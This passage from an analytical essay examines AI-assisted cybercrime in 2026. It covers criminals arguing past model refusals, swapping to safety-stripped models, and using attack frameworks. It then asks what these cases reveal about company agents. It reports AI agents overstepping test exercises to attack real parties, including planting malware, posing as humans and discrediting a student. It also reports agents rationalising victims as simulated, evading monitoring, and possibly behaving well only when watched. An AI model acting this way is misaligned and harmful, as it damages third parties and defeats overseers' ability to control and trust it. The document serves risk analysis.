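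The Chinese speaker's agent averaged more than 2,100 actions per session, while the Brazilian's averaged about eight. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because one covers all tool use and the other only shell commands. Neither operator supplied much technique. The Brazilian repeatedly asked how to run the code the model had written.

The bulk-mail sender shows that a small human contribution can still matter. This person knew a lot about email and much less about programming, and often told the model little more than "u do it". But when a report listed all 2,050 sent messages as delivered, the operator knew this was implausible and made the model investigate. The model spent much of the conversation repairing faults that its own earlier changes had caused. Without an operator who knew what normal delivery figures looked like, the model might have left some of those faults in place.

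As in the Mexican breach, users wrote some of their prompts to overcome the model's objections. A novice building a tool to overload websites with traffic got a basic version, but the model then began to resist and the novice had to keep arguing with it.

Finding AI on a criminal's server doesn't prove that the AI carried out the crime. One Turkish speaker used AI constantly for administration and also ran a scheme that mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, with up to 582 machines connected at once. Talos found no direct link between the recovered conversations and the mining software. Counting this as an AI-run crime would credit the model with work the operator may have done unaided.

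### Novices and experts with similar models

Talos concluded that what operators could do with AI depended largely on the skill they already had. Novices got programs that technically worked but that they couldn't improve much, while experts built automated systems for finding unknown software flaws. This is what one would expect from the five-stage example when models are good but not excellent.

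Talos had to judge the operators' skill from the same records that showed their results, which weakens the finding. An analyst who sees an impressive system may conclude that an expert built it, which would make skill and results appear linked even if they weren't. Talos did have some independent clues, such as the basic questions that novices asked. The most careful experts are probably missing from the records, as with other evidence from exposed servers.

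Anthropic studied 832 banned accounts and found only a weak link between skill and risk. This is compatible with Talos's result because Talos looked at the quality of what people built, whereas Anthropic scored how worrying each account was, and a novice with a mediocre tool can be very worrying.

A case SOCRadar found in November 2026 allows a closer comparison, because a low-skilled French speaker it calls BabidiGhost was using the same agent and model as a much more skilled French-speaking group. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* summarises the case. Over nine days, BabidiGhost typed 1,801 plain-language orders, the agent sent 5,779 requests to its model, and together they went after more than 50 targets. They stole an insurer's customer database and about 8.6 gigabytes of files from town halls, although BabidiGhost had trouble finding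 the agent's output files.

This would be close to an ideal test if ThreatRoundup gave success rates for both operators, but it gives them only for BabidiGhost. Still, the case separates two human contributions, direction and technical knowledge. Someone who types 200 orders a day supplies a lot of direction and persistence, but this person can't have supplied much technical knowledge, which must have come from the model and the harness.

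Trend Micro, a security company, describes a similar division of labour. A Russian speaker ran a network of infected computers without typing any commands into its control system. The operator asked an AI which machines were online or whether one of them held any interesting files, and the AI used the control system to find out.

In Anthropic's terms, BabidiGhost's uplift was probably more in depth than in speed or scale, because the operator could now do things that were previously impossible for them. An expert may mainly work faster and against more victims. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model takes a novice from no thefts a month to two and an expert from ten to thirty. The expert's uplift is ten times the novice's, but the novice's two thefts are better evidence of what the agent can do alone, because the expert's thirty depend heavily on the expert's own skill. Talos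 could therefore be right that experts gain more from AI, even though novices provide better evidence of latent exploitation ability.

Not all experts seem to gain much. In *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools*, BushidoToken (2026) writes that smaller and newer ransomware crews are trying out AI attack frameworks, but that people working with top gangs such as Akira and Qilin are "conspicuously absent" from the trend. These gangs may have little reason to change a method that already makes money. They may also be better at hiding their tools.

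### Attack frameworks anyone can download

Anthropic says that building the harness was the hardest part of GTG-1002's campaign in 2025. A year later, criminals could download a public framework for security testing, such as PentAGI, CyberStrikeAI or ARTEX, instead of building their own. Such a framework generally connects a model to standard security programs, divides the work among agents with different roles, keeps track of what they find and writes it up. Anthropic says that GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 used such frameworks, and that several operations in its September report ran on them or on modified versions.

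CyberStrikeAI divides an attack among 44 agents. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that an attacker used it in October to test at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. The framework gave the attacker a routine that worked the same way for every target, and it produced a report on each in the same format, with an index of evidence. The number of agents is little evidence of ability, since a designer can split the same job among more or fewer agents.

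TrendAI, the division of Trend Micro that found this attacker's server, examined two other servers at the same time. In the first case, a human led the attack and used a language model to speed up planning and programming. The campaign lasted 24 days, and the attacker stole land records, credentials and email from a server that still had its default password. In the second, an experienced operator used AI only to write tools and had run at least six campaigns since January. The clearest theft of the three came from a human-led attack, but, as with the DeepSeek agent and its owner, the targets differed too much to compare the methods fairly.

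ARTEX was on GitHub for about ten weeks before its author withdrew it on 8 October, saying that criminal use went against its purpose. Five weeks later the FBI warned that copies and a paid edition were still in use. According to YAC News, the FBI's alert covers attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which thieves took personal information on about 67,000 people. It also cites Microsoft's finding that some ARTEX intrusions reached privileged access in under three hours. (One copy, downloaded about 9,000 times, contained a hidden backdoor. Burglars can't always trust the people who sell them crowbars.)

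A framework can also contain know-how, as GTG-20006's skill files did. Talos describes a private toolkit called Hephaestus with more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 playbooks, or written procedures for particular stages of an attack. It ran for several months, could go from reconnaissance to lasting access without human action, and compromised a series of victims, mostly in Southeast Asia. Written know-how may also have helped an attacker steal thousands of credentials in a case Google reported. According to CyberInsider, the attacker combined a coding chatbot and a prompt with predefined agent instructions.

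However, the know-how that a playbook adds to a harness may come from a model rather than a human. Talos expects toolkits like Hephaestus to spread because AI can write them and then improve them by analysing its own logs.

In none of these cases did the same model attack the same victims both with and without an attack framework. The closest evidence is that some agents did well with an ordinary coding harness. The Chinese speaker in Talos's records used a coding assistant, which installed security programs for itself and wrote whatever else it needed. GTG-2002 and the attacker in Mexico both used Claude Code. So attack frameworks probably do more to increase the number of victims an operator can handle than to increase what an agent can do to each victim. That makes them less important for judging a company's own agent, which already has a coding harness and works in only one company.

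### One operator, twelve agents and eleven countries

One person can use agents to spread their attention across many targets. *BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, describes how a lone operator in Taiwan used a system of 12 agents, also called BOSSAI, against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including emergency services, banks, universities and military systems. Some of the agents built and maintained the system while others scanned and attacked. Acronis found the server that ran the system, with more than 90,000 files on it.

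The results were modest for such a wide campaign. The agents collected data or got into systems at about 10 organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). If the "hundreds" of targets numbered at least 200, the success rate was about 5% or less. In Thailand, the agents got data from three universities after the operator's system had selected targets at 45 institutions.

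Some of the successes were still serious. The agents took emergency dispatch records from seven districts of Taipei, including times and street-level locations. They also used a default password to log in to the database of a company that makes fire-dispatch technology. Acronis also mentions stolen medical data in its summary, but The Hacker News notes that Acronis's detailed account of a Taipei patient platform describes the records only as exposed.

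Acronis describes BOSSAI as a mesh of agents working together, but the agents couldn't communicate, so the operator copied the output of one and pasted it into another. A decent harness would have done that automatically. The operator had also told the agents not to ask for human judgement, even where it might have helped. They passed over a Honduran military base because they decided it was out of scope, and they produced more material than one person could read. A scanning tool also falsely reported a critical flaw at Taiwan's national disaster-response centre.

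In the five-stage example, the human can help whenever a stage fails. With hundreds of targets, one person can attend briefly to some failures but has no time for most of them. A larger campaign therefore comes closer to showing what the agents can do alone, although it includes many targets that a careful operator would not have chosen.

### The victim's part

BabidiGhost's campaign is an unusually good test of how much an attack's success depends on the victim's weakness, which is usually hard to tell, because the human, harness and model were the same throughout. SOCRadar analysed 14 of the targets in depth. The agent breached two and partly breached three, four resisted it, and it carried out only reconnaissance on the other five. The differences must have come from the targets, apart from those due to luck and the amount of effort.

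The insurer had left a dashboard program open to the internet with a flaw that had been public since 2023, and the town halls' files were protected by a weak administrator password. Elsewhere, neither the model nor its novice operator could get past routine precautions. A second login code blocked 11 of the agent's password-guessing scripts, and the agent couldn't reach any of the 49 bank addresses it found because the banks accepted connections only from approved places.

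The same novice was far more successful against a single kind of weakness. SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) reports that the agent took over 1,093 servers running Metabase, a dashboard program, in four weeks, or about 39 a day. The servers presumably all had much the same hole, so the higher count doesn't necessarily show more ability than breaching two of 14 targets. TrendAI wrote of its Japanese cases that AI had increased the attackers' workforce, but "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

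If a company's own agent committed a crime against it, the company would contribute to the crime's success mainly through the permissions it had granted the agent and how closely it monitored their use.

### Changing the model

Swapping one model for another in the same harness should show how much the model contributes. Criminals have done this, but usually because the first model refused to help.

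BOSSAI's operator used commercial models to build the system. Those models refused to look for weaknesses or exploit them, so the operator ran the attacks almost entirely on local models with their safety training removed. Acronis found that the local models were less effective, short of computing power and prone to mistakes, which suggests that the quality of the model mattered a great deal. But the commercial models never attempted the attacks, so nobody knows how many of the hundreds of organisations they would have got into.

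The Spanish speaker in Talos's records also replaced a model that refused with one that didn't, and the second got through the work quickly. As with BOSSAI, the swap changed the agent's willingness, and probably its ability too. The result alone doesn't show that the second model was better at hacking, because it may only have been less likely to refuse.

Tests on fixed tasks can separate the two. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a combined measure of cyber capabilities to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Its *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model on this measure, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

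Earlier tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two slightly older open models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because the two organisations used different tests and models.

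### What an attacker gives up by leaving the providers

An attacker can avoid a provider's refusals, logs and bans by running an open model. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months, which would mean that in October 2026 anyone could download a model about as good at hacking as the best closed models of March or April. Those closed models were newer than any used in GTG-1002's campaign or the breach in Mexico.

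The lag between open and closed models matters while models are imperfect. If half a year of progress raised an agent's chance of success at each of the five stages from 80% to 90%, an open model would succeed in 33% of attacks and the best closed one in 59%. Adding a human who fixes half the failures at each stage would give the same improvement, so a skilled attacker could make up for the weaker model, but a novice mostly couldn't. If models get much better, the same lag will matter less, because an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has little room to improve.

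Many attackers will be more than six or seven months behind, because the strongest open models need expensive computers, a problem BOSSAI's operator ran into. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the best models within a year, so a hobbyist's delay may be closer to twelve months than to six. Renting computers shortens the delay, but the attacker then depends again on a supplier who can ask questions or cut off the service.

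Nobody can revoke an attacker's access to an open model running on the attacker's own computer. BabidiGhost's activity, by contrast, stopped on 14 November when the key to the agent's model was revoked, although the programs planted on victims' machines kept trying to contact their operator for another day. Open models also tend to refuse fewer requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. According to The Decoder, AISI found open models much cheaper to run and their safeguards easy to bypass.

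A model that is half a year behind can still do harm. Researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

A crime committed with an open model sets a minimum for what the agents that companies trust with their passwords could do. If an agent running on a weaker model can get from one stolen credential to a company's data, an agent on a newer closed model could presumably do at least as well with the same tools and access. But a stronger model may succeed where a weaker one fails, so the many failures of BOSSAI's weaker models are very little evidence of what those trusted agents can't do.

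## Whether ability shown under orders exists without them

A company's own agent probably runs on a better model than most criminals' agents do, but nobody has told it to steal. The criminals' orders gave their agents guidance as well as a motive, so they may have affected whether the agents could succeed as well as whether they tried. GTG-2002's standing instructions included a checklist for each new network, and even the single message that apparently set off the DeepSeek agent specified the kind of task it should do. An agent acting without orders would have to turn a vague inclination into a specific goal, such as copying a particular table to a particular place.

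Many of the criminals' agents also had little information about the operations they were part of. GTG-1002's operators misled the model about the purpose of the work and split the work among separate agents, and the personas in the dating apps never saw the payments. An agent that exports a customer table after being told that an auditor needs it has shown that it can export tables. To steal the table on its own, it would use the same commands, but it would also have to choose the table, work out how the steps fit together, and continue despite any training against theft. Some of the agents' apparent ability to commit crimes may therefore have been an ability to do many innocent-looking tasks for someone who knew how they fit together.

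The obvious check is to look for attacks that no criminal ordered, and 2026 produced several.

### Victims that nobody had chosen

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing how well various models could hack. Its *Incident Report* says the institute ran such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had to complete a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent retrieves a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

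In the worst run, the testers' instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended way in. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) recounts that the agent first tried the approaches it was allowed, and failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, and decided to plant malware in a project there that belonged to strangers, expecting the machine to download it. The agent submitted a malicious change and emailed the maintainers, posing as a human user. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned them that the code was malicious, and SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent then tried to discredit him from a second account. The maintainers never accepted the change, though the agent kept pressing them until it reached its token limit.

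Willison (2026) quotes UK AISI's technical paper, which counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two exercises. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

An OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face that month during a security test. People had started the test, but nobody had told the agent to attack the company. When Hugging Face first described the attack, it didn't know which model was responsible. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported that an agent had taken tens of thousands of actions and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company's chief executive spoke of "initiating humans" whom it had not yet brought in, which suggested that a criminal had used the agent. OpenAI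 later admitted that the agent was its own and had escaped confinement during the test, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, adds that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, and that their task was a benchmark of maximum hacking ability.

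Anthropic has described four more incidents from exercises built by an outside partner. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other people's systems after it could not abort its task. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target because their names were similar, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the agent used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

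| Agent | What people had asked for | What it did unasked | When the people running it noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | A practice hack | Broke into third parties' systems | August 2026, about seven months later |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A practice hack | Took data from a real company and deleted records | By 30 July 2026, in a search of transcripts |
| Internal Anthropic research model | A practice hack | Broke into third parties' systems, then stopped | By 30 July 2026, in the same search |
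| Claude Mythos 5 | A practice hack | Published malware and used a stolen credential | By 30 July 2026, in the same search |
| OpenAI models | A benchmark of hacking ability | Broke into Hugging Face | About a week later, according to unnamed sources |
| Claude Mythos 5 at the AI Security Institute | A practice hack | Tried to plant malware in a stranger's project | 28 July 2026, the fourth day of the activity |

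(An OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that the government heard of it only in September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor.)

In the cases in the table, the agents supplied much of what a criminal's orders usually contain. They found a victim, or mistook someone for one, then made a plan and kept working on it. Anthropic's runs took 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the Python case, the agent also used a credential it had come across to reach somebody's data, as the ShinyHunters affiliates' agents did.

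But each of these agents was hacking because a tester had told it to, and Anthropic says that its models never deviated from trying to solve the exercise. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That seems a fair point about inclination, but it applies much less to ability, because an agent that can use a credential in a hacking exercise can still use one when its task is to fix the billing system.

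Agents doing ordinary tasks have also caused smaller harms that nobody ordered. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses an assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user wanted a place in the class but hadn't approved getting it that way. Anthropic (2026) mentions an agent that published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code, to make him change his mind. Neither case took much technical skill. Both suggest that an obstacle in an assigned task can give an agent a reason to misuse its access, even if it has no secret goal of its own. Such obstacles are common at work, for example when an agent lacks a permission its job requires.

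### Carrying on after learning that the victim is real

The agents in the table usually reasoned that their victims were simulated. If they believed this, they were in much the same position as GTG-1002's agents, which didn't know what they were part of. Their attacks would then prove little about an agent that knew it was robbing its employer.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much the belief mattered. An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change and added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, using simulated tools so that it could do no harm. In separate runs, they stopped the model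 and asked it about the situation.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 would more often than not answer that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with 16 statements, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

In Anthropic's own replays, information that real people were involved had more effect before the attack than during it. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early in the run, but in only 13% after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real. Timing may also explain why information about the victim did little in the replays by Järviniemi and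 colleagues, which started when the agent was about to strike. Anthropic suggests a kind of "momentum" as the explanation.

A company's agent would know from the start whose customers were in the database, so the drop from 83% to 13% is probably the better guide to how it would behave. The drop is reassuring about what agents are inclined to do, but it comes from replays of a single run. The agents that carried on are more useful evidence about ability, because they kept working competently when they knew the relevant facts. The criminals' agents may have been more willing because they lacked those facts, but there is no sign that this made them more capable.

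Opus 4.7 reacted differently from Mythos 5. It recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

It is also unsafe to take the models' stated beliefs at face value. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models sincerely took the internet for a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement because the models had read the evidence in a biased way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All 15 pointed towards a simulation, the answer that let the task continue. One argument was that the clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. Both investigations rely heavily on the models' written reasoning, which can leave things out. METR, an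 independent evaluator, is reviewing both sets of transcripts.

### Going unnoticed by the people in charge

An agent that abuses its employer's access on its own has to notice the opportunity without help and then hide from the people who hold its logs. Directed misuse hardly tests either ability, because a criminal tells the agent what to do and the agent has nothing to hide from its operator.

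The attacks that nobody ordered give a little evidence about whether agents have these abilities without orders. Mythos 5 noticed an opportunity when it saw the test machine contacting GitHub. The agents mostly didn't try to hide what they did. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents, and the false identities in the AI Security Institute's test were meant to fool the maintainers, not the testers.

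The agents still went unnoticed for a while. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed its agent's attack on Hugging Face only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. Unusual data transfers alerted the AI Security Institute. Anthropic missed the January break-in by Opus 4.6 even in its first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, and found it in August. An agent may not need much skill at hiding if nobody is looking, even at organisations that employ people to worry about this kind of behaviour.

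AI monitoring helps, but it can fail even when an agent has no plan to evade it. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. The monitor would have missed Mythos 5's malicious package because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

Other defences did better. Anthropic says that its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, catch these behaviours reliably, and that the filters on its Fable 5 model would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. A separate filter for coding agents would have stopped two of them. These defences may therefore make it harder for an agent to rob the company using it than to rob a test laboratory with the filters off. But the results come from the firm that sells the product, and the agents weren't trying to evade any defences.

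Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but the first limitation it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. Crimes committed under orders can't settle the question, because a model that had never hidden anything from its operator would leave the same record of crimes as one that could easily do so.

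### Thirty targets and one workplace

Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding against any one target. A criminal who attacks 30 targets has a 79% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95³⁰), if the outcomes are independent. An agent whose only target is its employer has a 5% chance. The criminal's success therefore doesn't show that the agent could probably rob its employer.

The agent could also try more than once, but its employer can remove it after a failed attempt, which a bank can't do to a criminal it has never heard of. Suppose the employer notices half of all failed attempts and removes the agent the first time it notices one. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of success, a 47.5% chance of getting the agent removed, and a 47.5% chance of failing unnoticed, after which the agent can try again. Its chance of succeeding before it is removed is 5 divided by 52.5, or just under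 10%. That is nearly double its chance on a single attempt, but still far below the criminal's.

However, the 5% chance of success is for an outsider, and BOSSAI's agents did about that well or worse. A company's agent starts with a login, which the stolen-credential cases show can be most of what an attacker needs. If the login raises the chance of success to 60%, an agent needs only one workplace to have a good chance of succeeding.

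A popular model also runs at many companies at once. If copies at 30 companies all had the same harmful leaning and each made one attempt with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 79%. This gives no single company reason to think its own agent more dangerous, but it should concern the model's developer. One copy's noticed failure could also expose the leaning they all share. Even if the companies noticed only one failure in ten, the chance that they noticed at least one among the 30 copies would be about 95%. A widely used model with such a leaning would therefore probably be discovered, unless its copies waited until their chance of success was much better than 5%.

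### Refusals and stronger models

When a model refuses a criminal's request, as BOSSAI's commercial models did, observers don't learn whether it could have carried the request out. The same is true when a model refuses a defender. Hugging Face's defenders asked a leading American model to help them investigate the attack, but its safeguards blocked the request. The company complained that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The defenders turned to GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, which went through more than 17,000 log entries for them. The American model failed to help because of its safeguards, so the results don't show that it was worse than GLM 5.2 at reading logs.

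A model's own refusal is some evidence about its inclinations, but a block by a separate filter is not, because the filter would stop a willing model too. The model keeps the ability in either case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in both sets of July incidents the models were intentionally running without cyber safeguards. The researchers had removed the safeguards to see what the models could do, and the models did more than the researchers wanted.

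Even a refusal by the model itself is less reassuring than it looks. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of seven models often attacked in situations where, if asked, they would have said that the attack would harm real people. The gap depends partly on the wording of the question, and it was clear in only three models when they were asked just whether the maintainer was real. A criminal's request is a bit like being asked, because it makes the harm obvious and gives the model a reason to judge it. An agent absorbed in a long task may never consider the harm. So a model could refuse to help thousands of would-be thieves and still steal something on its own initiative to get past an obstacle in a task.

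The criminal cyber cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 don't include Fable or Mythos. The malicious package incident gives a glimpse of what those cases leave out, because Mythos 5 started with nothing and reached a stranger's database without help. Better behavior also doesn't make a model less capable. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, it described the model as apparently the best-aligned it had released and, in the same list of findings, as more capable at working around restrictions.

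The criminal cases probably understate what current agents can do with their access. But a model that is better at hacking may be no better at forming its own aim or hiding it from its employer, and the agents in these cases didn't have to do either because they were following orders.

### What twenty quiet occasions are worth

Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its agent is the kind that would abuse its access. It then watches the agent on 20 occasions when abuse was possible and sees none. How much should the company lower its estimate?

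How much the company learns from 20 quiet occasions depends on how often a badly disposed agent would have done something visible. If the rate is 2% per occasion, such an agent has a 0.98²⁰, or 67%, chance of staying quiet through all 20. A well-disposed agent stays quiet every time. The chance that the agent is badly disposed therefore falls from 20% to 0.2 × 0.67 divided by (0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8), or about 14%, so the company has learned very little. If the rate is 20%, the chance of 20 quiet occasions is 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%, and the chance that the agent is badly disposed falls to about 0.3%.

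An agent that knows it can't steal will rarely try, so evidence from criminal cases that agents can steal raises the rate of attempts expected from a bad one and makes a clean record more reassuring. But the rate counts only visible acts, so a clean record is less informative if the agent can hide its attempts. An agent that would make an attempt on 20% of occasions and hide nine attempts in ten has a visible rate of 2%, and the company is back at 14%. The criminal cases provide a good deal of evidence about agents' ability to steal, but almost none about their ability to hide it.

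Nobody knows the true rate, and it clearly varies with the situation. In the AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, when it had internet access and the intended solution was forbidden. Anthropic's wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found seven comparably serious runs, but most of those transcripts can't have given the agent a chance to attack anybody, so they shouldn't all count as occasions. Even similar tests give different results. Opus 5 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs in one of Anthropic's reconstructions, but tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs in the institute's. If the rate is 30%, 20 occasions without harmful action would cut the company's 20% estimate to about 0.02%, but if the rate is 1%, they would cut it only to 17%.

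A model can also refrain from causing harm for the wrong reason. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with an unrelated third party that the model could attack. When a model held back, they recorded why.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
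| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect record at the final stage. Going by their reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly held back because the attack was wrong or not allowed, and GPT-5.5 mostly because it didn't expect the attack to work. That is the toddler outside the bank, with its thoughts written down. (The reasons are only indicative, since models often mixed them. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were made up, so its 32% is hard to interpret.)

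A model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it, so refusals shouldn't count as cases where a model could have sabotaged its work but didn't. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of research by four models, but two of them often refused to do the research.

The calculation also assumes that the 20 occasions are independent, and they often won't be. If the agent produced the same report from the same database 20 times, whatever kept it from visibly misbehaving the first time probably did so every time. In the extreme case, the 20 occasions count as one, and the chance that the agent is badly disposed falls only from 20% to 17%, even with a visible rate of 20%. If they count as four, it falls to 9%. Instances of bad behaviour can be linked too. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four different runs of one exercise,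 which looks more like one repeated mistake than four independent decisions.

An agent that waits is the worst case for this calculation. Suppose that half of all badly disposed agents act visibly on 20% of occasions, and the other half do nothing until they see a much better chance. Twenty occasions without visible action nearly rule out the first kind but are no evidence against the second. The chance that the agent is badly disposed falls to 11%, and another thousand such occasions would leave it there. It could fall further only if the agent also did nothing on an occasion that looked to it like the chance it was waiting for.

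Testers can try to stage such an occasion, but the agent may realise it is a test. UK AISI says that finding out whether models will misbehave, given the chance, is a significantly harder scientific problem than finding out what they can do. In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, suspected it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models are better disposed or just better at recognising the test. Nothing in their results suggests that these models were waiting for a better chance to misbehave, but a model that behaves well only because it thinks someone is watching would act the same in these runs as an honest one.
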